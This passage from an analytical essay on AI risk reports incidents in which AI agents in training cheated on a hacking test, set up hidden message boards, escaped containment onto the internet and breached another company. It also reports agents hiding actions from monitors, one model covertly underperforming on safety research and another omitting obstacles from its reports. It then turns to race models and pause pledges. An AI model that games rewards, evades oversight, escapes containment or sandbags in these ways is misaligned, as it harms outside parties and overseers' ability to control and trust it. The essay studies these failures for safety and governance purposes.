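Other evidence points to faults in the test. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them are probably impossible because the flaw named in the task can't be exploited. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossible tasks could also be considered a fault in the objective, since honest work can't earn the reward they offer. But even if OpenAI removed all of them, models might still cheat on tasks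 that are merely hard.

The models were also persistent. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that a model designed for long tasks often looked for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. In ExploitGym, agents with more time to reason were more likely to use the message board.

OpenAI traces the message board partly to other training in which models learned to work together using an official tool. It thinks they kept this habit when the tool was unavailable. This resembles the agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed, except that OpenAI found rare cases in which training had rewarded the unofficial communication too. It is even harder to explain why some agents ended their own runs to help others if they were maximising their own scores.

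In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses in its products. This could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. The result is encouraging for products, and it suggests that the models weren't pursuing a score regardless of circumstances.

Faulty rewards are still the most likely reason these models were so ready to cheat. The incident gives less support to Ngo and colleagues' worry that penalties teach subtler misbehaviour, because the agents openly described their attempts at deception in their written reasoning. Faulty rewards alone don't explain why the cheating reached another company, because that also depended on weak containment and a slow response.

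### Repairs before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In May, agents were already leaving one another messages during training. Late that month, an internal team saw them doing this and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using shared software as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

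On 5 July, after that software crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the software offline, revoked the agents' access, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found another way onto the internet and built a new message board the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents hadn't understood how significant the agents' messages were.

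This is the closest match to the repairs in Christiano's story. Staff saw a fault and repaired it within two days, but the repair didn't address the agents' reason for cheating. Staff could have done better without understanding the agents' motives. If somebody had treated the May messages as evidence about the training method, OpenAI could have investigated the rewards before running the July tests, though this would have delayed research.

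Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and began to contain its agents.

### Pauses, new rewards and a second escape

OpenAI (2026) then deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. It also paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code, and wrote that meeting higher security standards had caused great cost and delay. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

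A pause only gives developers time to change a model's objective. Much of what OpenAI planned was security and monitoring instead, including stricter limits on network access and automated checks of models' written reasoning. If those checks suggest a severe problem, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

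OpenAI also planned to change the rewards, which would address the cause more directly than anything it did in early July. It would use additional reward models throughout training to discourage misaligned behaviour, train models to be more honest about their actions, and reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in the scoring. It would also set thresholds at which misbehaviour during a training run requires a response.

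A reward model can penalise only the cheating it recognises. OpenAI says that it had already patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed, but that it still misses some as tasks become more complex and models more capable. We would expect this from Marklund and colleagues' argument about the number of possible tricks. Ngo and colleagues' worry about penalties would apply here too.

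The tighter containment failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents reached the live internet and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

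OpenAI said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The September repairs again mainly addressed containment. They provide little evidence about whether the new rewards work, partly because the research model may have done much of its training before OpenAI introduced those rewards. But the escape shows that at least one model was still using gaps in its environment two months after the Hugging Face attack.

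### A withheld release

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because of concerns about its behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" or with how it told users what it had done. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had overruled its testers and withdrawn the model only after releasing it to the public.

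OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own safety assessment of it. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already in use, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

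These comparisons don't include GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may be an improvement on it. But OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it communicated poorly with users, and GPT-6.2 did worse than the model people already had on one important part of communication. Similar test scores are also less reassuring when one model is better at recognising that it is being tested.

The delay must have been hard for OpenAI to accept. Bloomberg described OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a battle for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only days before Anthropic was due to enter the stock market. This suggests that a company will sometimes accept a delay of a couple of months despite commercial pressure.

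### Failures that never reach the record

All three cases come from OpenAI, partly because it published so much about them. A company that published nothing would appear to have had no failures. Anthropic has also reported incidents in which test versions of its models accessed outside platforms, according to Bloomberg. Even OpenAI's published cases are a small sample, since it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

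The outside investigators depended on the company they were investigating. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such a test as formal oversight. Wijk and colleagues stood by their findings in the Hugging Face investigation, but acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators had influenced some of their judgement calls.

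Their investigation also excluded the earlier incidents during training, so the evidence that OpenAI had rewarded cheating comes mainly from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

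Failures that leave no trace don't enter the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors catch 90% of clumsy cheating and 10% of subtle cheating. If agents cheat clumsily 100 times and subtly 10 times, the monitors record 91 cases. If training changes this to 10 clumsy and 100 subtle cases, the monitors record only 19, although the agents cheat just as often. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. It could be the last if, for example, training makes cheating subtler in this way.

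OpenAI nearly missed a subtler failure. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it helped with safety research. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to perform badly, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

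The researchers then gave the model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. It met about 10% of the hidden requirements in the safety tasks and 16% in the capabilities tasks. Marcus Williams, commenting on the result, said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. A simpler explanation was that it treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly.

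Whatever the reason for the shortfall, the researchers could measure it only because they had a matched task for comparison, which most real research lacks. If developers rely on AI for alignment research, as Christiano expects, a model that gets a third less done on safety work could slow that research without causing an incident.

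## Timing and coordination: what the interventions assume

People can choose the right precaution and still fail because they take it too late or because their rivals don't take it. Each problem makes the other worse, since persuading rivals can delay the precaution, and a country with little time is less likely to persuade them.

### Noticing, deciding and acting

Let N be the time people need to notice a problem, D the time they need to decide what to do, and A the time they need to do it. Let W be the time between the first usable evidence and the point of no return. An intervention can work only if

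N + D + A < W.

At OpenAI, N was by far the largest term. Staff saw agents exchanging forbidden messages nearly two months before the company connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The company then began to contain them almost at once. Governments may have the opposite difficulty, because they can read about an incident the day it becomes public and then take years to pass a law.

Nobody knows how long W is, and waiting for better evidence uses it up. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in assessing biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

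People can shorten each of the three terms in advance. The work Clarke proposes on warning shots would help them recognise one sooner. A rule for responding to a certain danger would spare them a long argument if that danger appears. Staff who have practised a shutdown can carry it out faster. A pause instead lengthens W, so it can be worthwhile even if it fixes nothing by itself.

### Eighteen months of talks

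METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete give a rough idea of how much can change while people negotiate. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 6-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |

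Suppose two governments begin talks when AI can do eight-hour tasks. After 18 months, it can do tasks of about 48 hours at the slower rate and about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work, at the faster one. If talks take 18 months and the governments want an agreement in force before AI can do 160-hour tasks, they have to start when it can do 27-hour tasks at the slower rate, or seven-hour tasks at the faster one. With faster progress, they therefore have to start when AI is weaker and they have less evidence of danger to show doubters.

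How dangerous a system is depends on what it has access to, what it is trying to do, and whether anyone would notice, so the length of the tasks it can complete doesn't measure danger. A system that can manage only short tasks could do more harm if it controls a factory's sensors than one that can work alone for a month but has access to nothing important.

The measurements are also uncertain. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. The two sides could therefore begin talks with estimates of AI's current abilities that differ 24-fold, about as much as AI would advance during the whole negotiation at the faster rate.

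In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The comparison is fair for institutions that start from scratch each time. A legislature can partly avoid this delay by giving a regulator standing powers to act when certain conditions are met, but it must then choose those conditions well in advance.

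### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how much caution developers would give up to finish first. *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

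A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

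*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

More rivals make every team less careful. A team that cuts its safety slightly wins some races it would otherwise have lost, but it also raises the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams, it would have won only one race in *n*, so each extra rival makes that drawback smaller and leaves the gain unchanged. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The teams don't cut safety to zero, because winning is worth little if the AI will probably cause a disaster.

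Close rivals are dangerous when teams can see one another's progress. The leader then sets its safety level at *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of success. Staying behind gives it a 60% chance of a result worth half as much to it, so the two options are equally good. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

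Putting μ = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, development is always safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to hurry. This complicates the case for more openness among developers, but the model covers only information about capability. It leaves out information about safety, which an inspector would mainly want, and any agreement that an inspector could enforce. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to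 build trust.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one.

In the same set-up, a promise to be careful needs checking because each team can gain by secretly breaking it. Suppose two teams with μ and *e* at 1 don't know their capabilities and agree to take every precaution. Each then has a 50% chance of success, twice what it would have without the agreement, with no risk of disaster. If one team secretly lowers its safety to 0.82, its own chance of success rises to 54%, its rival's falls to 34%, and the chance of disaster rises to 12%.

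These results depend above all on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. Without it, every team would choose complete safety. The model also assumes that the outcome is settled when the first team finishes, that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, and that nobody can punish a careless team. It therefore fits Bostrom's story of a single superintelligence better than Christiano's, in which thousands of firms deploy AI for years and can learn from one another's accidents. Teams that underestimate the risk would be more reckless than the formulas imply.

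### When caution pays

Even in this model, teams sometimes take every precaution without any agreement. Two teams with μ = 1 do so if the enmity between them is 0.5, because neither would lose enough from the other's success to justify skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, which would also reduce the number of teams.

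In a discussion of the model, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that developers may need some safety to be effective in the real world. Firms won't pay much for a system that deletes their files. If the model reflected this, safety would add to a team's score instead of reducing it, and the race would make everyone more careful. The reader also proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

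Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top" of this kind when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out which safeguards the company would need before it built or released more dangerous models. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and some companies also introduced filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring the largest developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, but it suggests that one firm can raise the standard for others as long as the precautions are affordable, as Anthropic says these were.

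Competition for a good reputation is less reassuring in Christiano's story, because customers reward the safety they can see. It could speed up the early repairs without helping to prevent the seizure of the sensors.

### What the experts agree on

Rivals who want an agreement have to decide what it should prevent, and even researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about this. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied. Their average estimates for each cause of catastrophe, given earlier, don't show how much they disagreed.

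The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of five named scenarios, and 20% for everything else. But at least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of them. Half the answers for a single hostile superintelligence lay between 5% and 20%. Answers differed from the average by between 9 and 18 points, compared with about 28 if the researchers had split into six camps that each believed in only one cause, so respondents weren't completely polarised. They also had little confidence in their answers, rating it at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

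This disagreement matters less for a joint pause, which would give people more time in nearly all the scenarios, than for a rule about who builds the sensors, which would help mainly in Christiano's. Opinions also change. By 2020, 69% of the respondents had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence since entering the field. A government that had prepared only for that scenario would have concentrated on the moment before release and given little attention to the gradual spread of AI through the economy.

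The survey has clear limits as evidence on coordination. It had no questions about interventions, its organisers advise readers to treat the results with caution, it is six years old, and it covers people who had chosen to work on these risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked at AI experts more widely and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them. Either way, a politician who asks several eminent AI researchers for advice may be told that no coordination is needed.

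### Rehearsing the negotiations

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that simulates an AI race, which the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, a team takes up to two political actions and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. Each team commits to its moves before seeing the others' and can keep some of its own secret. A human facilitator then decides what happens next.

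Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, but under time pressure these usually failed to produce terms that both governments could accept. When players did draft a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or war. In one typical deception, a company signed a treaty restricting dangerous research and then continued the research in secret. Spying was so common that players who had been careful all game sometimes found at the end that a rival had stolen their AI.

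Conflict between governments was a danger too, alongside misaligned machines. A government losing the race sometimes attacked the front-runner to stop it from deploying its system, because it expected the winner to impose its values on everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires a prior agreement that lets each government keep its independence, whoever builds the most powerful AI first. They admit that such a promise would be hard to trust. Each side would have to let the other check its most sensitive technology, which would take unprecedented cooperation.

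In other games, players often avoided catastrophe by pausing before they built the most powerful systems and using the time to check that these would be safe. Their chances were best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on a treaty with strict verification. But when governments took strong safety measures in the first turns, their attention sometimes drifted to other goals later.

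In many games, several teams built radically transformative AI in the last turn, and the facilitator rolled dice for each system. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. This differs from the race model, in which only the winner's safety matters. If each system independently has a 90% chance of being safe, two are both safe 81% of the time and four are all safe only 66% of the time.

The games can reveal moves that a planner hadn't thought of, but they can't show how often real governments would make them. Gruetzemacher and two of his co-authors designed the game, ran the sessions and supplied the recollections that the paper analyses. They had written records from only 17 of the 43 games. They also built some of the findings into the rules, since they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and made AI progress faster than they actually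 expected.

The players knew more about AI than most politicians do. In at least 39 games, some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training for it. Most players came from Europe and North America, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that China took safety at least as seriously as the United States reflects how these players imagined China. Players also face no real consequences when a game ends in catastrophe, and may break a treaty out of curiosity. The finding that late negotiations fail is more believable than most of the others, because the timing condition gives an independent reason to expect it.

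### A pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to make part of the decision in advance with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment should have shortened D.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. An executive had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

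Anthropic gives three reasons. The levels of danger turned out to be far more ambiguous than the company had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had acted slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. And no company could meet the requirements for the highest levels on its own. As an example, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers it impossible at present to protect AI models from theft by the most capable governments and thinks doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

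The ambiguity would have been a problem even without competitors. An advance commitment saves time only if people can recognise when it applies. Anthropic says it introduced safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure about its own models, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies to do the same. In terms of the timing condition, the policy reduced D for Anthropic but left N almost unchanged for everyone else.

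Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of AI that could fully automate the work of top research teams make a strong argument that their models haven't acquired dangerous goals and that even their own chief executives couldn't misuse them. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone, but it promises to follow the recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are too.

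A conditional promise of this kind removes the fear of being the only one to slow down. But if every company makes one and none can tell what the others are doing, they can all continue racing without breaking their promises. The promise becomes useful when someone can check what the companies are doing, and Anthropic suggests that outside bodies with authority over every leading developer should eventually do this.

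The new policy also requires the company to publish a report on its risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports. A government can use a report to learn what the company believed at the time of writing, but it would also need faster warnings.

This episode is good evidence that a voluntary pledge lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. The original policy lasted 29 months, with revisions. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions to the new policy by 8 July, although that edition still has the appendix on competitors. The episode is weaker evidence that competition makes pausing impossible. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have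 to stop while careless rivals continued. Later that year, OpenAI did unilaterally stop some of its training, for days or weeks at a time, after its agents had misbehaved. A company may find it easier to pause briefly after an embarrassing accident than to stop indefinitely before one.

### The case for staying in the race

Anthropic also argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the public would lose the benefits of its work. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators step in.

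To see what this argument requires, suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI. If the careful one wins, there is a 5% chance of disaster, and if either of the others wins, the chance is 20%. The overall risk is 15%. If the careful company withdraws and nothing else changes, it rises to 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

But the remaining teams might become more careful when a rival leaves, as they do in the race model. With μ and *e* at 1 and nobody knowing the teams' capabilities, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 50%. That model assumes that all teams are equally careful, however, while Anthropic's argument depends on some being more careful than others. In the three-company example, the pause would help if it led the other two to reduce their risk from 20% to below 15%. They might do so if they had been hurrying mainly to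 beat the company that left, but probably not if they were mainly racing each other.

The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to careless developers is reasonable, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and most companies probably see themselves that way. If they all believe this, each has a reason to continue. The argument also applies only to a company slowing down alone. A joint slowdown would avoid the problem if the careless developers joined and kept to it, and Anthropic itself recommends common rules for all the leading developers. Opponents of a joint slowdown need another reason, such as the delay to benefits or the likelihood that somebody would cheat.

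An agreement could even reduce the precautions developers need to take. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer has to protect its models against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Governments and companies that had joined the regime wouldn't need to guard against one another. If the United States and China both belonged to it, developers might no longer need a standard of security that is now out of reach.

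### What each intervention needs

The following table applies the two conditions to five kinds of intervention. The entries are rough judgements.

| Intervention | Who must agree | How others could check | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training objectives | One developer, if they cost nothing; otherwise its main rivals too | Inspect the rewards and training records, then test the model | Years for the research, but little once a method exists |
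| Limits on deployment | A regulator and the firms it governs; other countries, if the limits are costly | Inspect what each system controls | Months, and before people depend on the systems |
| Pause by one firm | Its own leaders | Check records of computer use and interview staff | Days or weeks |
| Joint pause | All the leading developers, and probably their governments | Monitor large data centres and chip supplies | Months, or less if the terms already exist |
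| Treaty | At least the United States and China | Inspect each other's most sensitive projects | Probably years |

Using a better objective requires the least cooperation from rivals, but outsiders would find it hard to verify because models trained on very different rewards may behave alike in tests. Inspectors would need access to the rewards, which developers regard as commercial secrets. The research may also take longer than W, and nobody can predict when it will succeed.

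Governments can limit deployment with the kinds of powers they already use for medicines and aircraft. It is easier for an inspector to check whether an AI system controls a power station than to determine its goals. These limits are hardest to apply to systems that a company uses only internally, especially for its own research, and several of the worst early incidents happened in internal tests.

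A single company can pause faster than anyone else can act, but how long it can stay paused depends on its lead. A company six months ahead that stops for six months loses its whole lead, and if its rivals haven't become more careful in that time, it now faces the closer race that Armstrong and colleagues warn about. A lone pause is most useful when the company knows what it wants to find out, or when others are ready to join.

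Governments could verify a joint pause partly by monitoring hardware. The most advanced models need enormous computing power, and only a few manufacturers make the necessary chips, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest considering rules for chip makers as well as AI companies. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but inspectors monitoring them would learn much less about a small team looking for more efficient methods, or about whether a cluster is running an old model or training a new one. A long pause would need more intrusive checks than a short one because a secret project would have more time to make progress.

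A treaty has to survive changes of government. In the role-playing games, the election of an American president from the other party often destroyed the trust that earlier players had built, because other states could no longer rely on existing agreements. A treaty would also need terms for what happens if one side wins the race anyway, and the loser would need a reason to believe those terms will be kept.

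Checks on AI may become less reliable as AI improves. Anthropic warns that AI systems could eventually do much of the research behind a company's safety case while also being good at deception, in which case developers would have to consider that much of the key evidence might be false. Inspectors who rely on AI to read training records or monitor data centres would have the same problem. Two governments that set up inspections now could still compare the AI's reports with their own experts' findings. In Christiano's story, people lose that ability before they lose control, so a treaty signed late might rest on inspections that neither side can trust.

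Governments can shorten the last step by preparing last-resort measures in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments plan early how they would nationalise AI companies, including what safeguards this would need and how to address the companies' concerns. In the United States, nationalisation might require emergency powers or a new law, and drafting a law could take longer than a crisis would allow.
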